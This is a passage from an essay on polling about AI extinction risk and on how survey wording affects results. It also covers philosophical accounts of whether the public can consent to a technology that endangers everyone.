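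We can't work out the most risk people would accept by combining answers, either. In Public First's poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity and 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw that much risk without asking for a pause. All of them could be among the 22% who didn't know whether to pause, so we can't conclude that they accept the risk. "Moderate" might also mean one chance in a thousand to one person and one in three to another.

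In a Future of Life Institute poll that used numerical probabilities, two thirds of respondents thought advanced AI had at least a 61% chance of doing significant harm to humanity if developed without proper safeguards. This is a forecast, though, and significant harm could be far milder than extinction.

### Little trust in companies or government

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% trusted them a lot. In Gallup (2026), 27% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but higher than in 2023 and 2024. Gallup's question covers all businesses that use AI, including a bank with a chatbot as well as OpenAI.

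People are suspicious of AI companies' motives but don't think them wholly bad. In a May 2026 poll, CBS News (2026) found that 78% thought the companies were encouraging the use of AI to gain more power for themselves, and the same share thought they wanted to replace human workers, but 71% thought they were trying to advance science and medicine. About half of Public First's respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity sincerely believe it, while 26% thought they were marketing their products.

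Most Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI, but most also doubt that it will do this well. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But two thirds doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. In a separate survey of registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

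Americans don't agree on who should oversee AI. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey preferred international scientific organisations, which were not among the choices Fox News reported. A government that wanted to ask the public to accept a stated risk would first have to find someone the public believed.

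### What AI researchers worry about

The public is more pessimistic about AI than the people who study it, but the two groups disagree mostly about benefits. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from the summer of 2024, with 4,260 usable responses from researchers who had recently published papers on AI. Of these researchers, 9% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an official survey the year before. Fewer than 1% of the researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Both groups named the same top three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

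The risk people will accept depends on the benefit they expect, so this difference in expected benefits could lead the public to refuse a risk that researchers would take, even if both groups agreed about the danger.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers to describe their biggest worry in their own words. About 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% who named malicious use and 10% who named misuse. Another 4% mentioned aligning AI with human values or keeping it under control. Answers about existential risk, alignment or control, advanced AI, disempowerment and unspecified safety fears together made up at most 12%.

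O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from this that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, and they urge policymakers to concentrate on harms that already concern the public. They also criticise Grace and colleagues' survey for asking researchers to put probabilities on extinction. But the two sets of results are compatible. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about fraud or propaganda, which she can already see. Asking for her single greatest worry measures her priorities, not how likely she thinks extinction is or how much risk she would accept. Roy Morgan found a similar pattern when it asked ordinary Australians open questions. Extinction was not among their five most common reasons for thinking that AI creates more problems than it solves.

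The comparison with the public is rough. About 8% of the invited researchers took part. They came from 92 countries, and most worked in universities. They also answered two years before Hubinger's warning, when the systems were much weaker. About a quarter of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 put the risk at 25% or more, which is not far from the third of Americans who now see a high risk of extinction.

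### AI in the midterm elections

The congressional elections of November 2026 were the first large vote in the United States after the September warnings, but they were hardly a vote on whether to build superintelligence. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's record on AI, but few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling it, so a voter who wanted slower development had no obvious party to choose.

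AI was also a low priority for many of the people who feared it. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of registered voters listed it among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not list it. Jain's title says they "don't care", which is too harsh, since a voter can rank rent above AI and still care whether humanity survives. In the exit polls published by CBS News (2026), voters most often chose the economy as their top issue, followed by the state of democracy.

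The closest thing to a direct vote on AI was a set of local measures on data centres, the large computer facilities that AI companies need. The proposed restrictions ranged from outright bans to zoning and approval rules. Most passed, including 21 in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Cato, a libertarian think tank that opposes a national ban on data centres, warns against reading the results as support for one. That warning suits its position, but residents who vote against a data centre may simply object to the noise. Companies can also build abroad, and Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia.

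## How the answer depends on the question and on who is asked

### Naming AI

The American pollsters who found that between a quarter and two fifths of people take the danger of extinction very seriously all named AI in their questions. For *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) did not mention AI when they asked 1,452 British adults, in the summer of 2024, to list the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. After weighting the answers to match the population, they estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI. Far more would name climate change (58%), nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%), or asteroids and other cosmic events (25%). The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on the subject, had used the same method and got 7% for AI in the United States and 11%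 in the Netherlands.

In 2023 the pollster YouGov showed Britons a list of possible causes and let them pick up to three. About 17% picked AI or robots, compared with the 9% of Elsey and Moss's respondents who named AI without a list. The list probably made more difference than that gap suggests, because most people in YouGov's poll seem to have picked only two causes, while nine in ten of Elsey and Moss's respondents gave three. By a rough calculation, AI made up about 3% of the causes people thought of for themselves and 8% or 9% of those they picked from a list.

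Elsey and Moss offer two explanations. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it, and then find the danger plausible, or they may think of it but worry that saying so would look silly. People in the first group have neither accepted nor refused the risk, because they had never considered it, while those in the second already have a view and will share it if the question makes it seem respectable.

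The 9% also doesn't measure how many people believe that AI could cause extinction. Respondents could give only three answers, so someone who put that risk at 10% would still leave AI out if they thought climate change, war and disease were more likely. Elsey and Moss suspect that this limit explains one of their odder results, that voters for the right-wing party Reform UK were the most likely to name AI. Fewer of these voters named climate change, which left room for another answer.

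### Words, percentages, ranges and sliders

In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, the research group where Elsey and Moss work, asked Americans to rate the chance that AI would cause extinction on a scale of words. It estimated that 66% thought this "not at all likely". In June it asked 2,407 Americans for a percentage chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median answer was 15%. If the two questions were otherwise the same and nobody changed their mind in between, at least 16% of adults would have called extinction "not at all likely" and also given it a chance of 15% or more. Other differences in wording may explain part of the gap, but many people probably had no number in mind until someone asked for one.

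The average answer in June was 26%, but few people's answers were close to that. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would have said exactly zero. Rethink Priorities advises anyone reporting such results to show the whole spread of answers.

Other researchers have used ranges and sliders.

| Form of answer | Who answered | Result | A weakness of the form |
|---|---|---|---|
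| Scale of words | US adults, April 2023 (Rethink Priorities) | 66% "not at all likely" | People may use the same words for 0% and 15% |
| Percentage | US adults, June 2023 (Rethink Priorities) | Median 15%, mean 26% | People with no figure in mind may pick a round one |
| Slider that starts at 0% | US voters, October 2023 (*Implications for Governance*) | Voters rated existential risks as likelier than experts did | Anyone who doesn't move the slider appears to answer zero |
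| Seven ranges | Audience of a Harvard talk, March 2026 | Median in the 40–60% range | One range covers everything below 5% |

The four groups differed in much more than the form of their answers, so the table can't show how much the form matters. But each form has weaknesses that would distort answers to a question about acceptable risk. In the Harvard survey, a person who put the risk at one in a million had to choose the same range as a person who put it at 4%, and the researchers counted both as 2.5%. Someone willing to accept a risk of at most 1% would accept the first risk and reject the second. The survey also labelled its middle range "roughly a coin flip", which may have attracted people who didn't know.

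In the slider survey, described in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, each likelihood slider started at zero, which may have kept some answers low. Respondents rated the likelihood and impact of 18 dangers, from lost privacy to extinction. The median voter finished the whole questionnaire in about ten minutes, which leaves an average of at most 17 seconds per rating. The experts used the same sliders, so the finding that voters were more worried than experts is more reliable than either group's figures.

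*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison because it used two scales in the same experiment. Participants who had read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence rated AI as more capable of causing such a disaster than participants who had read no headlines. On a scale from 1 to 5, the difference was 0.25 points and statistically significant. On a scale from 1 to 10, it was 0.31 points, about half as large in proportion to the scale, and was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. A researcher who had used only the longer scale might have concluded that the headlines had no effect.

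### Leaving out the benefits

In an online debate about AI policy, one participant predicted that a large majority of the public would want to be "very very cautious" with any technology that had at least a 1% chance of causing extinction. An opponent agreed that people would say so in a survey but thought the question was misleading, because it left out that AI could also make people's lives dramatically better and because "very cautious" could mean anything from ordinary regulation to a ban. The opponent expected most people who knew about both the risks and the benefits to want to go ahead carefully.

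It is fair to criticize most national polls for asking people how afraid they are without saying what they might gain. This criticism applies less to the Queensland question about a 1% risk, which offered benefits in return.

A comparison in a survey question can favour one side as much as an omission can. A pollster who compared superintelligence to risky surgery, as Bostrom does, would probably find more people willing to take the risk than one who compared it to Russian roulette, even if the odds were the same.

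The simplest model in Bostrom's paper recommends launching superintelligence at up to a 97% risk that everyone dies, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average and people would otherwise have only 40 left. An online critic proposed a different deal with the same average, in which the launch would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% their 1,400 years. The model recommends this deal too, but the critic expected almost everyone to find it morally repugnant. Humanity would survive the second deal, so a person who cared about extinction above all should prefer it. If the critic is right about how people would react, they care a great deal about things the average leaves out, such as who dies and whether anyone chose it.

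A more balanced question might read: "Imagine independent scientists agree on these facts. If companies build a very advanced AI in the next ten years, there is a 1 in 100 chance it will kill every person on Earth. If it does not, doctors will be able to cure most diseases, and people in all countries will live about 20 years longer. If companies wait ten more years, the chance that the AI kills everyone falls to 1 in 1,000, but people who die during the wait will miss the cures. Should governments let companies go ahead now, make them wait, or forbid this AI altogether? Or are you not sure?"

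This version of the question includes how many people would die, who would benefit and what would be lost by a delay, and it offers "don't know" as an answer. Half of the respondents should read about the benefits before the danger, in case the order matters. Different groups should see different odds, such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. If all the groups answered alike, the researchers would know that people were reacting to the thought of extinction and ignoring the probability.

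Any wording of the question assumes something about the size of the benefit and the risk. Bostrom would say that 20 years is far too small a benefit, and Häggström that 1 in 100 is far too small a risk. Without settling that dispute, researchers can offer 20 years to some people and 1,000 to others, and report how much the answers change.

### Rejecting the premise

Even a balanced question works only if people accept its assumptions while they answer. In 2025 a blogger paid an online polling company to survey Americans, with a few hundred answers to each question. In one poll, 75% thought building superintelligent AI would be a bad idea and 6% thought it a good idea. In another, only 35% thought superhuman AI would ever be possible, up from 25% about six months earlier. Even using the 35% figure, at least 40% of Americans opposed building superintelligent AI without being convinced that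 it was possible.

The blogger then asked about a benefit that AI optimists often promise, a world where everyone could work on whatever they liked, for as long as they liked, and still live well while robots did everything else. Only 51% said this would make the world better, and 25% were against it. The blogger suspected that the robots had put people off, and wrote a version in which goods appeared by magic, without taking anything from anyone. Support fell to 38%. A third version, in which everyone earned ten times as much, got 39%.

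The blogger's readers had several theories about this. One thought people dislike any offer that sounds too good to be true. If a stranger phoned to ask whether they wanted to save half of their car insurance, most would say no and hang up, although they would like the money. Another reader thought the world of plenty would be hell after two years, because people with nothing they had to do would waste their lives. Under either theory people would answer no, whether because they reject the premise or because they accept it and don't like the result.

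People can also accept a gamble because they reject its premise. In 2023, about 13% of Americans put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero. If told to assume a 1% risk, some of them might accept it because they still believe the real risk is zero, so their answers would not be evidence that they tolerate risk. A researcher could ask respondents afterwards what chance they had in mind and whether they had believed in the benefits, then report separately on those who had accepted the question's assumptions.

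The same polls suggest that people find a long life more attractive than wealth. When the blogger asked people whether they would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth, with the right to change their minds, 66% said yes and 14% said no. Jones's model also gives longer lives much more weight than extra consumption. But the immortality question was about what people would choose for themselves, and the question about plenty was about what would be better for the world, so the results aren't strictly comparable. Many who said no to immortality mentioned overpopulation and inequality, yet the answers hardly changed when the blogger added that both problems were solved. Perhaps people didn't believe that, or their real reasons were different.

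The results are rough. The polling company's terms didn't allow the blogger to name it, so nobody else can check how it finds its respondents. With a few hundred answers, the margin of error can reach seven percentage points, though that is small compared with the gap between 6% and 75%.

### Present harms and extinction

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in all, mostly Americans, plus 1,500 people in Britain. They had ChatGPT rewrite the headlines and opening lines of real news stories in the style of the New York Times, so that the stories would differ in content but not in tone. Participants read five stories about existential threats, five about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, while a control group read none.

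The stories about existential threats did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In every group of the third experiment, participants rated existential disasters as less likely in the next ten years than present harms, and AI as less capable of causing them. But when asked how significant each outcome would be if it happened, they rated existential disasters about the same as present harms. A disaster that ends humanity is worse than a biased hiring program, so participants must have used the scale loosely. Because the likelihood question covered only ten years, someone who expects superintelligence in 2045 could rate a disaster as unlikely and still be very afraid of one.

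Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children rather than extinction. In the study, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. On each of 15 screens, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. According to the paper, this is because people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to dangers they can connect with their own lives.

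The researchers work for organisations that want the public to put pressure on politicians over AI, so they had good reason to look for whatever message works best. Their method ranks messages against each other and does not measure how likely people think extinction is. A mother may believe that AI could kill everyone and still find a message about her children more compelling. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can lower a theme's average a lot. Mental health would have averaged zero, exactly the middle of the scale, without a strange line about an AI therapist that lowered its score.

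Forcing people to choose also exaggerates differences they might otherwise barely notice. When the Bay Area blogger asked Americans which AI risks worried them, and let them name more than one, 57% named losing control of AI and 56% named lost jobs and lower wages. Extinction can also attract attention. Coxon's resignation post found a huge audience the following year, though the size of that audience doesn't show whether readers then did anything.

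Both papers suggest that most people don't hold their opinions about extinction from AI very firmly. In the Zurich experiments, five short news items raised participants' ratings by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, equivalent to one person in four moving up a point. Trippenbach and colleagues note that about 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but few seem to do anything about it. In the June 2023 survey, Americans gave an average of 26% for extinction, but an estimated 68% worried at most "only a little bit" about AI's negative effects in their daily lives.

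People who hold their forecasts loosely may still be firm in refusing the risk. A passenger may have no idea whether a jump over the bridge carries a 1% or a 10% risk and still be certain that she doesn't want the driver to try. Neither paper tested how firm people's refusals are. Researchers could do so by asking the same people the same trade-off question twice, a month apart, and giving them a good argument for the other side in between.

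### Who is in the room

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Several researchers have since asked people whether they agree with it, so we can compare how different groups answer the same question.

| Who answered | When | Share who agreed |
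|---|---|---|
| 273 Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | About 40% |
| 2,407 US adults (Rethink Priorities) | June 2023 | 59% |
| 1,001 US voters (YouGov for the AI Policy Institute) | July 2023 | 70% |
| 89 people at a Harvard talk | March 2026 | 93% |

At one university, 40% of one group agreed, compared with 93% of another. AI had improved a great deal in the two years between the surveys, but most of the difference surely comes from who answered. Rethink Priorities also found the most disagreement among the youngest adults, which fits the result for undergraduates. By contrast, a small change of wording mattered very little. When Rethink Priorities asked whether people supported the statement instead of whether they agreed with it, 58% said they did.

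Soares gave the talk, which was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Harvard's Division of Science and its library hosted it with a local bookshop, and about 180 people came. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, a Harvard physics teacher questioned him and raised objections for about 35, and the audience then asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares and the physics teacher co-wrote, reports the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

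The audience's average estimate of the risk was already 50.5% before Soares spoke, probably in part because people who think a danger is absurd rarely attend a talk about it. They were also told to assume that AI companies would go "largely unimpeded", which probably raised the estimates of those who expect governments to step in. The paper acknowledges both problems.

After the talk, the average estimate was 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and they became more confident. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Some of those who changed their answer may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though the survey was anonymous.

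An hour was enough to change many of the least informed people's estimates and make them feel surer of the new ones. This is rather good evidence of how unsettled a new opinion can be, but the exercise is a poor guide to what the public thinks. We don't know how the same 15 people would have responded to an hour with a persuasive optimist.

### What a few conversations can show

Before turning to polls, the Bay Area blogger questioned people in person at NeurIPS, the largest conference of AI researchers. On a walk in 2024, friends had disagreed about how much their circle differed from everyone else, and the blogger had claimed that half the people at NeurIPS wouldn't know that AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can. The blogger asked 38 people there. Some who didn't know guessed, including one who said "Amazon general intelligence",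 but 63% knew the term.

Even if those 38 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 47% to 77%, so the original guess of one half might still have been right. But they were just the people the blogger happened to approach who agreed to talk. The blogger always brought someone along and noticed that people's enthusiasm in answering varied with the companion. If a companion can affect how people respond to a factual question about three letters, an interviewer could easily affect how they respond to a question about human extinction.

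A small sample can still give an accurate result. At another AI conference in 2025, the blogger asked 21 people for their p(doom) and got a median of 10% and a mean of 18.7%. AI Impacts' much larger survey of December 2024 had the same median and almost the same mean. But nobody could have known from the 21 answers alone that they were so close, and if two people had answered 90% instead of 10%, the mean would have risen by almost eight points.

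Claims about what ordinary people would accept often rest on even less evidence. Häggström expected most people to refuse a 1% risk of extinction, but one reader was willing to accept it. Häggström replied that this view clashed with his experience of ordinary people, which he admitted was anecdotal. The reader suggested a study and warned him not to take the result of a referendum for granted.

One reader who would accept the risk is enough to disprove the claim that everyone would refuse, but not the claim that nearly everyone would. Suppose Häggström asked ten people and all ten refused. If 26% of the population would accept the risk, ten people drawn at random would all refuse about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). So even if all ten refused, a quarter of the population might accept. The 95% upper bound on the share who would accept is 26%, and he would need 299 refusals in a row to bring it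 down to 1%.

This calculation applies only to a random sample, and neither Häggström's acquaintances nor his blog's readers are one. If half the population would accept, the chance that ten randomly chosen people would all refuse is 1 in 1,024. If he nevertheless found that everyone he knew refused, the most likely explanation would be that he knows an unusual set of people, and asking more of his friends wouldn't correct for that.

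Conversations uncover reasons much better than polls do. Häggström's reader said that without superintelligence, humanity would probably not last another thousand years or would end up under a dictatorship. The reader also compared AI to an operation, which surgeons should normally postpone until it is safe, and concluded that research on making AI safe should come first. The reader accepts a hypothetical 1% risk but thinks the real risk is moderate to high, and agrees with much of what Häggström says. A pollster who offered only "accept" and "refuse" would have counted this person as a supporter of going ahead.

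Talking to a few people is also a cheap way to test a question before paying for a thousand answers. Some of the people at NeurIPS who knew the right answer wondered whether it was a trick question. The blogger also let people explain their views on immortality in their own words, and took the objections for the next version of the question from their answers. For a question about extinction, a dozen conversations might show that people take "catastrophe" to mean mass unemployment, or that they don't believe any company would share a cure.

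### Does using AI count as agreeing to the risk?

If survey answers depend so much on wording, perhaps we should look at what people do. The opponent in the online debate about caution made this argument using genetically modified food, which many people tell pollsters they are wary of but most eat without much concern. People may answer surveys without thinking because answering requires no sacrifice and changes nothing. By the same reasoning, if someone tells a pollster that AI might kill everyone but still uses a chatbot, her use of it shows what she really thinks.

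The comparison fails because avoiding modified food protects a person from whatever risk she thinks it poses to her body, while avoiding chatbots leaves her just as likely to die in an AI catastrophe as someone who uses them. Suppose a billion people use AI, and the risk of extinction would fall by one percentage point if they all stopped. If each user contributes equally, one person who stops lowers the risk by one in 100 billion. Few people would give up a useful tool for so small a reduction, even if they would vote to stop AI development.

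If she also counts everyone else, a one in 100 billion risk multiplied by 8 billion lives is 0.08 expected deaths, or about one death for every 12 or 13 users. A strict believer in expected values might feel obliged to stop, but few people reason this way, and Häggström's doubts about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses apply here too. If she hasn't done this calculation, that hardly shows she agrees to the risk.

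Everyday use of AI also falls short of informed consent. Only 9% of British adults named AI as a likely cause of extinction without a prompt, so many users have probably never heard that some of the people who build AI think it could kill everyone. Some use it because their employer tells them to. The systems they use also aren't the ones that Soares and Hubinger fear, and a person who is happy with software that summarises her email has not thereby consented to superintelligence. People who never use AI bear the same risk, and other people's use can't show that they accept it.

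Researchers could learn more from people's use of AI if people's choices involved safety. For example, if two chatbots were equally good but one came from a company that had agreed to independent safety tests, researchers could see how much extra people actually paid for that caution. Buying the chatbot would still not amount to consent.

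## What consent means when everyone bears the risk

### Permission in medicine

Informed consent became the dominant standard in medicine during the twentieth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, it replaced an ethos in which patients trusted their doctors to decide for them. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to the cruelty of Nazi experiments, declared the voluntary consent of medical research subjects "absolutely essential".

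A surgeon has to explain the danger in terms the patient understands, and the patient is free to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this freedom gives one person without expertise a veto against any number of physicians. The veto is easy to accept because it affects almost nobody else. A patient who refuses a new heart valve doesn't stop other patients from getting one.

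AI companies would struggle to meet either condition. They could disclose their own estimates of the danger, but the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson warns in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. Letting people refuse would be harder still, because nobody can opt out of an extinction the way a patient can leave a hospital. Companies would also have to ask early. Häggström notes that testing a model means running it inside the company, so a dangerous one could do its damage before the public release, when people might expect to be asked.

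### The veto problem

Some ethicists have proposed informed consent as a way to legitimise the risks of new technology. *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) compares its use in the two fields. Hansson thinks informed consent does not work for technology. If everyone may refuse, almost any project that affects many people becomes impossible. If some people may not refuse, Hansson objects to calling the arrangement "informed consent", because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström applies this dilemma to AI.

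A universal veto would also stop activities far less risky than building AI. You could forbid me to drive in your town, because I might run you over, and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal, because the smoke might harm my lungs. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". He also objects that consent lets people accept or reject a finished proposal but not help develop the alternatives. A vote on releasing a superintelligence, for example, would come after a company had decided against building something narrower.

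In 2008, the philosopher Jukka Varelius examined whether people could give informed consent as a group. Swedish law allows something similar by letting a municipality veto a store for spent nuclear fuel on its land. That veto protects the town because the fuel can go elsewhere, but a town that voted against superintelligence would share the danger wherever a company built it. The residents who lost the vote would also not have consented to the result. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong welcomes the idea of group consent but says that its justification is still controversial.

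Häggström thinks the closest parallel to advanced AI is perhaps Wong's subject, spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet. This would affect everyone alive and many people not yet born. Under a leading set of principles, researchers should ideally obtain the prior informed consent of everyone their work affects. Wong thinks this is practically impossible, but points out that consent does not have to be explicit. It might also be inferred from the similar risks people already accept, as Starr did for electricity and skiing. But this method assumes that people's values are the same in politics as in the marketplace and don't change over time. It also gives great power to experts who claim to know what the public has already accepted.

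Wong argues that the form of consent people prefer depends on their ideal of democracy. Those who want citizens to take part directly tend to demand explicit consent, while those content with elected representatives may require less. He also distinguishes using consent to make a decision legitimate from using it to justify the danger to each person exposed. A properly elected government could have the authority to approve a risk and still owe an explanation to the people it endangers.

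### Paying instead of asking

Philosophers have proposed several substitutes for each person's permission, and one hypothetical case can test them all. A machine has a 1% chance of killing everyone on Earth at once, and otherwise gives everyone 20 more healthy years. A drug added to the world's water supply, by comparison, would kill one person in a hundred at random and give everyone else the same 20 years. Each person faces the same odds with both, but the drug is certain to kill about 80 million people, while the machine will probably kill nobody.

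In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people may violate one another's rights without permission if they pay compensation. He argued that people would live in fear of attack even if they knew the attacker would compensate them. He also objected that compensation covering only the victim's loss lets the violator keep all the profit, whereas someone who needs permission may have to share the profit to get it.

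Nobody can be compensated after extinction. If the drug killed some people, the survivors could support the victims' families, though they couldn't compensate the dead. If the machine failed, no families, courts or company would be left. The threat of a lawsuit gives a chemical firm some reason to be careful, but it gives an AI company no extra reason to prevent a disaster that nobody survives.

No company has enough money to compensate everyone in advance. At Jones's figure of $100,000 a person for a 1% risk of death, this would cost about $34 trillion in the United States alone. A government could raise that much only by taxing the people it meant to compensate. The 20 extra years would have to serve as the compensation, and some people would not accept that.

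Nozick also asked how small the chance of a harm must be before imposing it no longer violates a person's rights. A right against every risk would forbid driving. Hansson explains that a cut-off is also hard to defend, because if it is wrong to steal even a penny, there is no principled way to say which risks are too small to matter. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, finds that work on which risks are compatible with people's rights is still only philosophical sketches. But we do not need an exact cut-off to judge a 1% risk. The most common proposals for a negligible risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Hansson found hardly any above 1 in 10,000, and a 1% risk is 100 times that.

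### What nobody could reasonably reject

In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the test of an action is whether we could justify it to each person on grounds that they could not reasonably reject. We compare people's objections one at a time, so many people's small complaints do not automatically outweigh one person's large one. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* describes a dispute over whether to judge a risk by each person's prospects beforehand ("ex ante") or by the losses that follow ("ex post").

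Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging a risk by each person's prospects. Someone with 40 years left could expect 59.4 years if the machine ran, so she would have more reason to object to a ban than to the risk. If only years of life count, the machine is acceptable on this view, and so is the drug, although it would certainly kill 80 million people. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that this version of contractualism cannot explain why the eventual victims of a risky practice deserve compensation. That is a serious flaw in the drug case, but after an extinction there would be nobody to compensate.

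Judging by losses protects the drug's victims. Their objection is stronger because each of them would lose 40 years with the drug, while each of the others would lose only 20 without it. But similar reasoning could rule out a new motorway, since a few drivers will die on it. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents this as a dilemma. If contractualists consider actual outcomes, they can hardly justify the risks of most public policy, and if they consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their theory differs from cost-benefit analysis.

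The machine poses a further problem for the version that looks at losses, because it may never kill anyone. If a possible death counts in full however unlikely it is, nobody may do anything that could kill someone. If we multiply the loss by its 1% probability, a loss of 40 years counts as only 0.4 years, against almost 20 years on the other side, so we may use the machine. A contractualist who reasons this way would forbid a drug that kills 80 million people but permit a gamble with 8 billion lives. Someone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad would probably judge the two the other way round. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live under, which would let people object to the machine even if it worked.

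Whether an objection is reasonable also depends on the alternatives. Suppose a 10-year wait would cut the machine's risk from 1% to 0.1%. A 30-year-old with 50 years left would gain about eight months of expected life from the wait. An 85-year-old with six years left would die before the machine ran, and so lose almost 20 years. Her objection to waiting is much stronger, however many 30-year-olds would gain from it. A contractualist who wants to wait would therefore have to count more than years of life. The 30-year-old could reasonably object that the machine endangers her children and everything else she hopes will outlast her.

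### A fair exchange of risks

*Seven Myths of Risk* (Hansson 2000) proposes that everyone has a right not to have others expose them to risk. Others may normally override this right only when the exposure is in that person's own interest. Whoever imposes a risk must therefore justify exposing the particular person to it, even if the risk is worth taking for society as a whole. Hansson has also described the condition as a fair system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. Driving roughly fits, since drivers endanger one another but all benefit from being able to drive.

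Hansson is partly concerned with how risk is distributed among people. In one of his examples, a chemical plant has a serious gas leak. The manager can send in a repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10, but Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse because it would be unfair to the repairman. The machine doesn't single anyone out in this way. Its owners face the same 1% risk of extinction as everyone else, so they can't be accused of endangering others while staying safe themselves, which is a common complaint about dangerous technology.

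The benefits and the power to decide could still be very unequal. A farmer in Malawi doesn't expose the staff of an AI company to any comparable danger in return. If he could never afford the treatment that adds the extra years, he would face a 1% chance of death without any benefit, which would clearly violate Hansson's condition.

If everyone received the full benefit, the exchange would look generous. For someone with 40 years left, about five extra months would make up for a 1% risk of immediate death, and the machine would add 20 years. But Ms Smith may still care more about her children's survival than about her own old age. If she decides what counts as her interest, she has a veto again. Otherwise, whoever decides for her can approve a risk she has refused.

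### What people would agree to

A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have to ask what the patient would agree to if awake. Hypothetical consent applies the same question to public decisions. In the ideal version Wong describes, we ask what fully rational people would choose under fair conditions. In another version, we assume the unequal power and scarce resources of the real world. Both are easy to apply because neither requires asking the public.

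The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin questioned whether an agreement that never happened could bind anyone. Wong points out that if the fairness of the imagined procedure justifies the decision, consent may add nothing to the justification. He also doubts that people with incompatible ideas of a good life would all accept the same procedure.

Hansson notes that rational people also disagree about how to handle risk. Someone who wants the highest average would run the machine because it offers 59.4 years on average. Someone who compares only the worst outcomes, as John Rawls suggested for choosing the basic principles of a society, would refuse, even if the danger were one in a billion. The result of an imagined vote therefore depends on which rule we assume the voters use.

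Surveys are better evidence of what people would agree to than a philosopher's guess. Half of the Australians surveyed in 2025 turned down a similar gamble, so the group did not clearly give permission even in a hypothetical. Unlike the unconscious patient, most adults could also be asked.

### Children and people not yet born

More than two billion people are children. A parent can agree to an operation for a child's own good, and might accept the extinction risk from AI for the same reason. But another child's parent could refuse, and both children would face the same risk either way.

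People who do not exist yet cannot give or refuse consent. *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* (Gunderson, 2008) describes a similar debate about inheritable genetic changes as "mired in philosophical confusion". Gunderson concludes that the principle of informed consent gives no reason to restrict such changes. Most bioethicists base the principle on individual autonomy, and it is hard to see how a decision could override the choices of someone who has never existed.

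If AI kills everyone, future people will never be born, so none of them can complain. If it works, they will live longer. Counting only the complaints of people who eventually exist would therefore make future generations appear to support the gamble, even at a 50% risk of extinction. Few people would conclude that losing the human future doesn't matter. Anyone who cares about that future needs another reason to protect it, such as a duty to those who came before us or the value of future lives themselves.

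### Other people's attitudes to risk

Someone who decides for others could also consider those people's attitudes to risk. The philosophers Lara Buchak and Richard Pettigrew think the decider should, and would give more weight to cautious people. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (The Monist, 2024) that there is little reason to consider other people's attitudes to risk unless one is their legal proxy or elected representative.

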